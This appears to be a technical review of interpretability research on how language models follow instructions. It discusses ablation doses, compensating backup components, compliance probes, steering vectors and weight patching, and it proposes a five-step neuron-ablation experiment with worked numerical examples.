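Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, worked out how far an ablation moves a neuron relative to its normal variation. They gave four models pairs of statements that differ in one detail, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. If v is the value that replaces a neuron's activation, the dose is

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus that on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the opposite statement.

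If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, the midpoint is 4 and Δ for the true statement is −2. Replacing the 5 with zero is a dose of 2 × 4 / (−2) = −4, which moves the neuron four times as far from the midpoint as the false statement does. If the two activations were 50 and 48, the dose would be −49. This effect is greatest for general neurons that stay highly active whatever the task, and zeroing them could break a model even if the model makes little use of the information they carry.

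Mean ablation avoids the worst of this problem but can miss an effect that a neuron has on every instruction. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) switches off shared neurons in models that score answers, and finds that mean ablation gives more variable results than zero ablation. A result that holds under both methods is probably the safest evidence.

### When other parts make up for the loss

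An ablation can also make important components look unimportant. When a model completes a sentence with the right person's name, it relies mainly on three attention heads. Yet according to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on in response to damage. In each of their four models, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the true-or-false verdict. They varied the dose to those neurons and measured what units further along contributed to the correct answer. The contribution was close to a straight line:

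contribution = own + γ × dose

Of 81 units that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which the researchers call counterweights. With γ = −1 and own = 0, for example, a counterweight works against the correct answer by 1 in the undamaged model, contributes nothing at a dose of 0, and supports the correct answer by 1 at a dose of −1. The unit follows the same rule at every dose, even though the change looks like repair.

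The 81 units were chosen because their output vectors promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, and the only task studied had a one-word answer, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports more mixed results. It removes ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, one at a time. Heads that normally suppress copying almost completely stop doing so, much as counterweights would, while the net contribution of backup heads grows. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backup heads doesn't reproduce that growth, so the backup heads must be responding indirectly.

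Whichever account is right, the observed loss is what remains after the rest of the model has adjusted. *Conditional Co-Ablation* addresses this by measuring how much damage removing each component does, first in the intact model and again after the main group is gone. A component that matters much more the second time is a likely backup. The same test would help distinguish a group of general neurons that is idle from one that other neurons can replace. Neither the legal study nor the vision-language study includes this test, so the small losses in Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA could have either explanation.

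## Whether instruction following has one shared mechanism or several

If some general neurons do help a model follow instructions, they could all belong to one mechanism that handles every instruction, or to several mechanisms that each handle only some. The 2025 study of general neurons can't distinguish these possibilities because it compared instruction types two at a time. For example, if three instruction types each had a list of 100 neurons and every pair of lists shared 50, the same 50 neurons could be on all three lists, or each pair could share a different 50, with no neuron on all three.

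What researchers learn about how a model follows one kind of instruction should apply to every other kind if the model uses a single mechanism, but only to instructions that need the same skill if it uses several.

Most research on this question uses constraints, which are rules about the answer that can be added to almost any request, such as "use only lowercase letters". They are convenient because a short program can check whether an answer obeys them. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, includes 25 kinds of constraint. The same constraint can apply to a summary or an email, so a constraint isn't an instruction type. But a mechanism that handled every instruction would have to handle constraints too.

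### A signal that predicts compliance

One internal signal that shows whether a model is about to do as it was told would be good evidence for a single mechanism. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for such a signal in four chat models. They combined five constraints, such as including or avoiding certain keywords, with the same 100 writing tasks, such as a resume or a joke about a programmer. They recorded each model's internal vector r just before its answer began, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

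score = w · r + b

The team chose the direction w and the constant b so that prompts with compliant answers get higher scores. They measured how well the scores separate successes from failures by AUROC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | New tasks, familiar constraints | New constraint |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 0.77 | 0.52 |
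| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The signal carried over between writing tasks but hardly at all between kinds of constraint, and training on 25 kinds didn't help. Heo and colleagues infer that the models have no "global" dimension for following instructions.

The scores for new tasks may overstate what the probe detects. If the team pooled the five constraints, as their description suggests, a probe could score well just by identifying which constraint the prompt contains. For example, if a model obeyed one constraint 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, a probe that only told the two apart would reach an AUROC of 0.81. Phi-3-mini, which has the highest score in the table, obeyed one of the five constraints every time.

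The scores for new constraints may understate how much the constraints share. A keyword that suits the topic is easy to include and hard to avoid, so the same internal signal would predict success at one constraint and failure at the other, even if the model used the same neurons to process both requests. Consistent with this, the probe did slightly worse than guessing on forbidden keywords in two models (0.44 and 0.45), although differences that small could be noise. The probe transferred best to including keywords, scoring 0.67 in the larger LLaMA-2 model.

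Heo and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the models' internal vectors. This raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points, while adding random directions lowered it by 2 to 8. They had trained the probe on all five constraints together, so its direction may combine separate signals. In two LLaMA-2 models, rewording a prompt shifted the internal vector along this direction more than changing the constraint's difficulty did. The signal that predicts compliance may therefore depend partly on how a request is worded.

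Models' behavior also suggests that following constraints isn't one general skill. Pyatkin, Malik and Graf (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested models on 58 new constraints and found that most models had overfitted to the small set in existing benchmarks. This is only indirect evidence about mechanisms, because a model may recognize what a new constraint requires but fail because it lacks a skill such as counting.

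### A separate vector for each constraint

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, used one recipe to steer models toward many constraints. They paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with versions that also asked for valid JSON, a data format. From the internal vectors at the last token, they calculated

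v = average of (r with the constraint − r without it)

and divided v by its length to get a direction u. To steer the model on a new request, they added c × u to the residual stream in one layer, where

c = (average of r · u over requests with the constraint) − (r · u for the new request)

If requests for JSON average 12 along u and the new request is at 3, for example, the method adds 9 units of u.

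Steering with a vector worked even when the prompt didn't mention the constraint. Across four models, compliance with format constraints rose from about 10% to about 30%. At the highest strength, a vector for brevity shortened one movie plot from 15 sentences to one.

These results show that models represent many constraints as directions in the residual stream, but not that the constraints share a direction. The vector for JSON promoted tokens such as "{" and "json", while the one for lowercase promoted "lower". The most effective layer also varied, from layer 16 for answering in German to layer 28 for bullet lists.

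The vectors could still have a common part. If g represents "there is a rule to obey", the vector for JSON might be g + s(JSON) and the vector for lowercase g + s(lowercase), where s is the part specific to each instruction. Subtracting the activations for requests without a constraint would leave g in both vectors. But steering a model with the whole vector doesn't show how much of the effect comes from g.

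Stolfo and colleagues found that the vector for "do not use this word" made the word more likely. They instead suppressed the word by subtracting the vector for including it. At the point they measured, the model seems to have represented the word more strongly than whether to use or avoid it. A neuron that responds to that word could therefore be active for two opposite instructions without helping the model tell them apart.

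Vectors from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 also steered the base versions, and in the smaller model they worked better than the base model's own vectors. The base models must already have components that can turn these vectors into capital letters or JSON. This fits the large overlap that the 2025 study found between trained models and their base versions.

### Nine tasks and a general probe

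In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) argue against a universal mechanism. They studied three instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used nine tasks, which were to control an answer's character count, word count, JSON format, topic, sentiment, formality or toxicity, or to include or exclude a given word. They trained specialist probes for each task to detect whether a response complied, and general probes on all nine tasks together.

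The general probes had average accuracies of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.63 in the three models, compared with about 0.75, 0.76 and 0.71 for the specialists. Guessing would give 0.5, so the general probes' improvement over guessing was between 62% and 85% as large as the specialists'.

The gap of 4 to 8 percentage points is small compared with the variation within each average, which combines probes from different layers and different parts of the text. Accuracy was near 0.5 before the response began and peaked at the end of the response, more than 20 points higher. The gap may well be real, since general probes were consistently worse, but it isn't large enough to show that the tasks have little in common.

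A small gap also would not show that the tasks share a signal. A linear probe can add the directions for several tasks, as in w = w(JSON) + w(topic) + w(sentiment), and do fairly well on each task even if the directions are unrelated. Applying a specialist probe to a different task is a better test. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that such transfer was weak and occurred mostly between tasks that need similar skills.

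They also removed the information that one task's probes use and checked the effect on other tasks. Their method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear probe, deletes its direction from the activations, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats. If the deleted directions are perpendicular, have length 1 and form the rows of a matrix W, the remaining vector is

r′ = r − WᵀW r

For example, deleting the direction (1, 0) from r = (3, 4) leaves r′ = (0, 4). If every task relied on one signal for compliance, deleting it for one task should hurt probe performance on all nine. Instead, deletion affected only a few other tasks, and often removing task A's information hurt task B but not the reverse. The team tested probes on recorded activations, so these results don't show whether deletion would change the model's behavior.

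The authors conclude that models coordinate several linguistic skills, but the skills weren't the same in every model. When the authors grouped tasks by how similar their deleted directions were, word count fell into a group with character count and JSON in Gemma, but with toxicity and sentiment in Llama. In Qwen, the probes also relied heavily on general features of language, as the any-text explanation would predict.

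### Judging a response and reading a request

A more basic limit is that these probes detect whether a finished text obeys a request, not how the model reads the request. Rocchetti and Ferrara collected responses in advance, some from four language models and some from existing text, and ran them through the models they studied. To make a noncompliant example, they paired a request with a correct response to a different version of the same task, such as a request for five words with a 20-word sentence.

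This design largely explains why accuracy was near 0.5 before the response began. The same request could come with a compliant or a noncompliant response, and a model that processes text from left to right has no information about which will follow. The result is therefore poor evidence for the paper's claim that models monitor compliance while writing and don't plan for it beforehand. In Heo and colleagues' study, the models wrote their own answers, and the vector just before the answer predicted compliance, at least for familiar constraints.

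The pairing also creates a problem for the JSON task, whose versions asked for JSON about different subjects, such as an animal or a vehicle. If the team swapped responses between versions, a "noncompliant" example would still be valid JSON, and the probe would be detecting that the response was about the wrong subject.

Separate directions don't imply separate neurons either. Suppose neuron A's output vector is u₁ + u₂ and neuron B's is u₁ − u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular. Together the neurons add 2u₁ when both activations are 1, and 2u₂ when A's activation is 1 and B's is −1. Two constraints could therefore have unrelated directions and still use exactly the same neurons.

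### Moving neurons from a trained model to its base version

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, examined single neurons and attention heads. They copied a component's weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base version, leaving everything else unchanged. They then measured

recovery = (s(patched) − s(base)) / (s(tuned) − s(base))

where s is the similarity between the model's internal vector and a constraint's steering vector. If s is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.25 after the transplant, the neuron recovers 10% of the difference.

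The main experiments used three pairs of Llama models and six IFEval constraints: writing in capitals, avoiding commas, adding a title, dividing the answer into sections, using quotation marks and highlighting passages. The team chose these six because the method from Stolfo and colleagues gave usable vectors for them, but the vectors for the other constraints were too weak. The results may therefore not hold for constraints that models represent less clearly.

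All six showed a similar pattern. Neurons in early layers supplied information about the constraint, attention heads in middle layers collected and relayed it, and neurons in later layers turned it into output. In tests on writing in capitals, removing a few important heads sharply reduced performance. Transplanting those heads into the base model restored little of it, while transplanting important early neurons restored much more.

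The link between early neurons and heads was weaker for some constraints. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the team traced which early neurons supplied the 20 most important heads and compared them with the neurons that weight patching had found. The overlap averaged 51% for capitals and 25% for avoiding commas. Over all six constraints, the average was between 34% and 37% in all three models.

The stages were similar across constraints, but the most important neurons and heads overlapped only to a limited extent. When Sun and colleagues transplanted the 2,000 most important early neurons for one constraint, recovery was typically greatest on that constraint and partial on others. They describe this as a common template, with partly different components for different constraints.

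Some of the low overlap may come from errors in the ranking. Testing every neuron exactly would take about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest, so the team screened neurons with a much faster gradient-based estimate. The top 1,000 neurons from the two methods overlapped by 80% in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest. If the estimate misses about half of one constraint's important neurons, it could also miss many that two constraints share.

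Weight patching also can't detect a shared mechanism that existed before instruction training. If training left a neuron's weights unchanged, transplanting them has no effect and the neuron scores zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. The neurons that differ between constraints may therefore be later additions to a shared mechanism in the base model.

Different cognitive domains can use separate sets of neurons, while some attention heads represent a task in the same way across different styles of prompt. The idea of a common template is compatible with both findings, though they seem to conflict. It also suggests that several groups of general neurons may do similar work for different instructions.

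### Different circuits for the same computation

Low overlap doesn't prove that two sets of components have different functions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed this by keeping a task fixed and changing only how common its words were. The model receives a sequence such as "A B C D", some other words, and then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". The team used four ranges of word frequency and a mixture of all four, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

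A circuit here is a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Circuits for different frequency ranges had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from repeated searches on the same range overlapped by only 0.39 to 0.80, so most of the difference between ranges came from variation in the search rather than from specialization.

To see whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. They then compared the gains in accuracy:

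transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the condition the connections came from

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 in their own condition and by 0.733 in the others, or 97% as much. In the other models, this ratio was 81% to 96%. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

This is probably because the model has several routes for the same computation. The search removes connections one by one as long as the output barely changes, so small differences in the input can determine which route remains. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the performance missing from the strictly shared core, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unstable.

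The method could also detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt if it began with one token, and to recall an answer memorized in training if it began with another. In six models, ablation confirmed that these two rules relied on different components.

| | Copying, different word frequencies | Two rules with different components |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
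| Overlap between repeated searches | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81% to 97% | −6% |

The first token works much like a very short instruction, so at least in these small models, two instructions led to two mechanisms. But the team built the task to produce that result, so it doesn't show how often separate mechanisms form in ordinary language models.

Even circuits for the same computation weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The authors attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. A second task, choosing between "is" and "are", didn't show the same pattern, but connections specific to one frequency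 range again transferred well, with 94% to 99% efficiency.

These circuits don't distinguish individual neurons, and neither task involves a written instruction. Still, the study weakens any argument for separate mechanisms based only on overlap, including one based on the limited overlap between neurons for different constraints in *Weight Patching*. The transplant results are stronger evidence because they test whether one constraint's neurons work for another. The transplanted neurons worked best for their own constraint, but they also produced partial recovery for others, so they weren't completely specialized.

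Conversely, requests for the same task don't always use the same mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes variants of a task that keep the rule for the correct answer but change the sentence structure or complexity, such as by mentioning three people instead of two. A circuit found on one variant carried over to another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Transfer may have been much worse than between sentences with rarer and more common words because these variants differ more from each other.

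## An experiment that could separate the explanations

The methods needed to tell the four explanations apart already exist, but nobody appears to have used them together on general neurons. The five-step test proposed here combines them and would work on any open model. LLaMA-2-Chat 7B is a sensible place to start because Zhang and colleagues reported general neurons in it and it has no router to complicate the comparison. Repeating the test on a current model would show whether the result holds beyond one old model.

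### Step 1: Build the inputs

The inputs differ in their words, in their meaning and in whether they ask for anything. One set for classification might look like this:

| Input | Example | Same words | Same meaning | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | Classify the review below and give only the result | – | – | yes |
| Reworded request | What kind of opinion does this critic hold? Answer with a single label | no | yes | yes |
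| Other task | Summarize the review below and give only the result | all but one | no | yes |
| Plain statement | The clerk will classify the review below and give only the result | yes | yes | no |
| Reworded statement | An editor sorts opinions into types, using a single label for each | no | yes | no |
| Unrelated text | Rain fell on our harbor until noon | no | no | no |

The same review follows every input, and researchers would need perhaps 200 such sets for each instruction type.

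The plain statement contains all nine words of the original request in the same order but is not a request. A neuron that responds to those words should be about as active in the statement as in the request, while a neuron that helps the model carry out requests should be much less active in the statement.

This comparison is fair only if the request and the statement differ in little else. The statement's first three words shift the rest to later positions, so the request needs a neutral opening of the same length, such as "In this case". The verb also changes from a command to a description. *Imperative Interference* (2026) treats commands and statements of fact as different social acts even when their content is the same. A neuron that detects the grammar of commands could therefore be mistaken for one that detects requests. Adding requests that have the grammar of statements, such as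 "I want you to classify the review below", would separate the two.

Chat markers are another possible source of overlap, so researchers should run each input with and without them. They should also read the model's replies to the plain statements. If the model classifies the review anyway, it has processed the statement as a request, and the item can't serve as a control.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) set a good standard for the rewordings in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. They had a language model write 200 versions of each instruction and checked every one by hand. A program should also confirm that the two wordings in a pair share no tokens, including function words. For the unrelated text, researchers could follow Davidson and colleagues, who chose control passages with about the same length and the same probability under the model as the instructions they replaced.

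### Two studies that ran part of this on instructions

Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared different tasks that were worded similarly. For example, one instruction asked for the comparative form of an adjective and another asked for its antonym, using the same set of adjectives. The team copied the model's internal vectors from the last token of an instruction into a run that contained only the adjective. This moved the correct answer up the model's ranking, so the vectors carried information about the task before the model had processed the adjective. Copying vectors from two layers together produced a larger gain than the sum of the gains from copying each alone. If neurons behave similarly, researchers who ablate them one at a time will underestimate their effects.

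Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, came closest to the plain-statement control. They placed the same command in a prompt either as a request to execute or as a note to summarize. In one pair, the first prompt told the model to carry out the command "Calculate 24 plus 76", and the second asked for a summary of a note containing only that command.

Each of 60 commands appeared in both roles, in six families of paraphrases, and with and without quotation marks, which gave 1,440 prompts for each of two models. A linear probe on the residual stream distinguished the two roles with an AUROC of 0.92 in both models, even when the team reversed the link between role and quotation marks after training the probe. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51, close to chance.

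The models therefore seem to represent whether a command is meant to be obeyed, and quotation marks don't explain the difference. But the second prompt is also an instruction, because it asks for a summary, so the probe could be separating two tasks, or the words "execute" and "summarize" and their synonyms, instead of a request and a statement. Neither study recorded individual neurons.

### Step 2: Select neurons on one half and check them on the other

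Researchers select general neurons using the requests in one half of the sets. They must leave the statements out of the selection, because choosing neurons that respond more strongly to requests than to statements would bias the experiment toward finding that difference. All paraphrases of a request should stay in the same half, so that the second half contains new wordings.

The number of instruction types a neuron must be listed under to count as general strongly affects how many neurons qualify by chance. Suppose that each of the six types has a list of the top 10% of the 352,256 neurons in LLaMA-2-Chat 7B. If the lists were random, about 5,600 neurons would appear on at least three of them, but only about 19 would appear on at least five. Researchers should select neurons once by frequency, to stay close to the original study, and once by attribution, and publish every cutoff.

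Studies already commonly use separate data to select neurons and test them. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected units on 500 sentence pairs and ablated them on 500 others, and Li and Subramani selected neurons on 1,000 examples per task and tested them on 200. Repeating the selection on several random splits would also show how much the list of selected neurons changes by chance. Makou and colleagues found that such chance variation accounts for a large part of the difference between circuits.

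A group of neurons that passes the check may still not do what it seems to do. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) zeroed 12 neurons in a small Qwen model during a multiple-choice test on capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27% on the original questions and by 24% on ten new ones, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

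### Step 3: Measure overlap above chance

For each kind of input in the second half, researchers list the top 10% of neurons and count how many general neurons are on the list. The chance level is 10%, and the correction that Olson and colleagues used for experts gives

overlap above chance = (observed share − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10)

In a hypothetical result, 82% of the general neurons are on the list for plain statements, 37% on the list for reworded requests and 28% on the list for unrelated text. The corrected values are 80%, 30% and 20%. Most of these neurons would be responding to the words, since they stay active when the request is removed but not when it is reworded.

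Researchers then repeat the count using only the tokens of the nine words that the request and the plain statement share. Each of these words occurs equally often in both, so any difference would have to come from the context, including whether the model is reading a request, and not from word frequency.

Some neurons may become active only after the model has read the whole request, so researchers should make a separate list of neurons for the last token before the reply. Because that token is the same in every input, differences in activation there can't be caused by differences in the current word.

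### Step 4: Ablate the general neurons beside matched controls

Researchers switch off all the general neurons together, then do the same with control groups. Each control neuron should come from the same layer as the general neuron it is matched to and have a similar firing rate and magnitude (the size of the activation times the length of the output vector). Magnitude has to match separately on requests and on plain text, because switching off a control that is active only on plain text would remove too little when the model processes requests.

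Very active neurons may have no close match. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) handles a similar problem with sparse autoencoder features by adding random features to the control group until the combined vector removed is as long as the target group's. The same method would work for neurons, but the control group could be very large. If a general neuron adds a vector of length 2 and ordinary neurons add vectors of length 0.1 in unrelated directions, matching it takes about 400 ordinary neurons, because the length of their sum grows with the square root of their number. It would be best to also report a control with the same number of neurons as the target group.

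The experiment needs more than one control group, since a single draw can be unusually harmful or harmless. With 100 draws, researchers can see where the general neurons fall in the range. If ablating the controls also does a lot of damage, the model is fragile at that point, and researchers can learn little about the general neurons from the result. *Prune to Probe* (2026) rejects such cases even when ablating the target group does far more damage. In this experiment, researchers could ablate a smaller group instead.

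The replacement value is the hardest choice. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that an ablation can do harm by deleting information or by inserting a misleading value. To reduce the harm from misleading values, they searched for the constant that damages the model least. For the median attention head or feed-forward block in GPT-2 small, this constant did 11% as much damage on one task as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation.

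But the least harmful constant, like the mean, can't reveal the importance of a neuron whose activation never changes. The activations of Yavuz's 12 neurons barely changed, with a typical size of 2.53 and a variation of only 0.12 between questions. This explains why zeroing the neurons mattered and swapping in values from other questions did not. In *Different types of syntactic agreement*, the damage from zero and mean ablation was almost perfectly correlated in five models whose average activations were close to zero, but much less correlated in GPT-2, whose averages were often further from zero. The choice of value is thus likely to matter most for neurons that are always active.

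A reasonable solution is to use two values that answer different questions:

- Zero shows whether the model needs the neuron's output at all.
- The neuron's average on plain statements shows whether the model needs what changes when a statement becomes a request.

The second value biases the comparison of losses toward the instruction explanations because it barely changes the neuron's activation on plain text. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 on requests and 0.5 on statements. Replacing it with 0.5 shifts the average by 1.5 on requests and not at all on statements. Replacing it with the midpoint, 1.25, shifts both averages by 0.75, so researchers should check that any difference between the losses remains when they use the midpoint.

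The ablation should skip the first token of every input. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) removes one direction from the internal vectors of 19 models and traces most of the resulting rise in perplexity to that token. When the removal skipped the first token, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the models. That study didn't ablate neurons, but a similar effect could make a neuron seem essential to all text when it matters at only one position.

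### Step 5: Compare the loss of compliance with the loss on plain text

Compliance means giving the kind of answer the request asks for, whether or not that answer is right. Bigoulaeva and colleagues score it separately from accuracy, by counting any answer of a valid type. If a model is asked to classify a glowing review, it complies even if it answers "negative", but not if it writes a poem.

Compliance is a percentage and perplexity is not, so the two losses need a common scale. Researchers could measure both as choices between two continuations. For compliance, they would check whether the model gives a higher probability to a compliant reply than to an equally fluent reply that does something else. For plain text, they would check whether it gives a higher probability to the real next word than to a plausible wrong one. Scoring fixed continuations also avoids the errors that build up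 in long answers. Researchers should still report compliance in freely written answers, since those are what users see.

The plain text must contain the same words as the requests. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to a single word, which lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer they tested. If neurons that detect words behave similarly, removing them will do the most damage to text that contains those words.

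The four explanations make these predictions:

| Explanation | Step 3: where the general neurons stay active | Step 3: shared tokens, request compared with statement | Step 5: loss of compliance | Step 5: loss on plain text with the same words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared skill | Requests that need the skill, in any wording | Different | Large in either wording | Small |
| Shared concept | Requests and statements with the same meaning, in any wording | Similar | Large in either wording, if the model uses the concept | Moderate, and similar after rewording |
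| Vocabulary | Any input with the same words | Similar | Anything from none to large, but smaller after rewording | Anything from none to large, but smaller after rewording |
| Any text | Everything, including unrelated text | Similar | Large | Large, and about as large on unrelated text |

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the undamaged model scores 90% on both compliance and plain text, and removing matched controls lowers each score by 2 points. The table shows two possible results of removing the general neurons.

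| Invented result | Loss of compliance | Loss on plain text | Difference after subtracting controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 points | 2 points | (30 − 2) − (2 − 2) = 28 points |
| B | 30 points | 30 points | (30 − 2) − (30 − 2) = 0 points |

With 200 prompts, the standard error of a fall from 90% to 60% is about 4 points, so a difference of 28 points would be clear but one of 5 points would not.

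In result A, the general neurons do something the model needs for following requests but mostly doesn't need for predicting plain text. This counts against the any-text explanation but doesn't rule out the vocabulary explanation, because the model may need a neuron for the word "classify" to recognize the task and hardly need it to predict ordinary text. Rewording the request tests the vocabulary explanation. If compliance still falls by about 30 points, the neurons don't depend on the wording. If it falls by only 4, they were mostly detecting words.

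The any-text explanation predicts result B, which a study that tested only compliance couldn't distinguish from result A. If researchers get result B, they should check the unrelated text next. Another loss of about 30 points there would mean that the neurons serve language in general, while a loss of 3 would mean that they depend on the words or the meaning of the request. The reworded statement would then show whether the words or the meaning matter.

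### Estimating how many neurons fit each explanation

General neurons are probably a mixture, so it makes more sense to estimate shares than to declare one winner. Five of the inputs allow this for each neuron. Its average activation is approximately

activation = t + m × (same meaning) + w × (same words) + s × (request)

where each bracket is 1 if the input has that property and 0 if not. The unrelated text gives t, the reworded statement adds m, the plain statement adds w as well, and comparing the reworded request with the reworded statement gives s. Here are four invented neurons:

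| Neuron | Unrelated text | Reworded statement | Plain statement | Reworded request | Original request | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | t = 1.8, any text |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | m = 1.7, concept |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | w = 1.6, vocabulary |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | s = 1.7, possible skill |

All four neurons have the same activation on the original request, so a study that recorded activations only on requests could not distinguish them. The original request can also be used to check the formula, because a neuron's activation on it should equal the sum of all four parts. If neuron 3 had an activation of 4 on that request instead of 2, it would be responding to the combination of a word and a request, and would belong in a separate mixed group.

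Sorting neurons this way will produce some errors, which researchers can measure on neurons they have already identified by other means. For word detectors, Cho and colleagues offer two scores based on a feature's 20 strongest activating tokens. The first is the gap between the two strongest activations, divided by the strongest. The second is the share of the 20 tokens that are forms of one word. Suppose the sorting puts 90% of known word detectors in the vocabulary group, along with 10% of other neurons. If 34% of the general neurons land in that group, the corrected share of word detectors among the general neurons is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 30%.

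Activity alone doesn't show that a neuron performs a skill, so researchers should repeat steps 4 and 5 on each group. They should report both the number of neurons in each group and the damage from removing it, because the two may give very different impressions. For instance, any-text neurons could make up 60% of the general neurons, while removing another group that makes up only 5% causes most of the loss of compliance.

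### Outcomes that would stay ambiguous

If compliance falls only with the original wording, the neurons respond to words, but those words may be the ones that specify the task. Researchers could test task words such as "classify" separately from function words such as "the", but this would not fully separate the explanations, because detecting a task word is both a response to vocabulary and a first step in following the instruction.

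A neuron can also represent a concept that a skill uses. If the neuron is active in both statements and requests, and removing it stops the model from complying however the request is worded, the results fit both the shared-concept and shared-skill explanations.

Predicting ordinary text sometimes requires the same skill as following an instruction. To predict the word after "The critic's verdict was, in short," a model has to judge the review much as it would if asked to. Removing a neuron for that skill would also worsen the model's predictions on ordinary text, and this would look like evidence for the any-text explanation. Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving such passages out, but they are unlikely to find them all.

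If removing the general neurons does no more damage than removing the controls, the general neurons may be idle, or other neurons may take over their role. Makou and colleagues report the smallest effect their test could reliably detect. Without a similar estimate here, finding no difference could also mean that the test used too few prompts to detect one.
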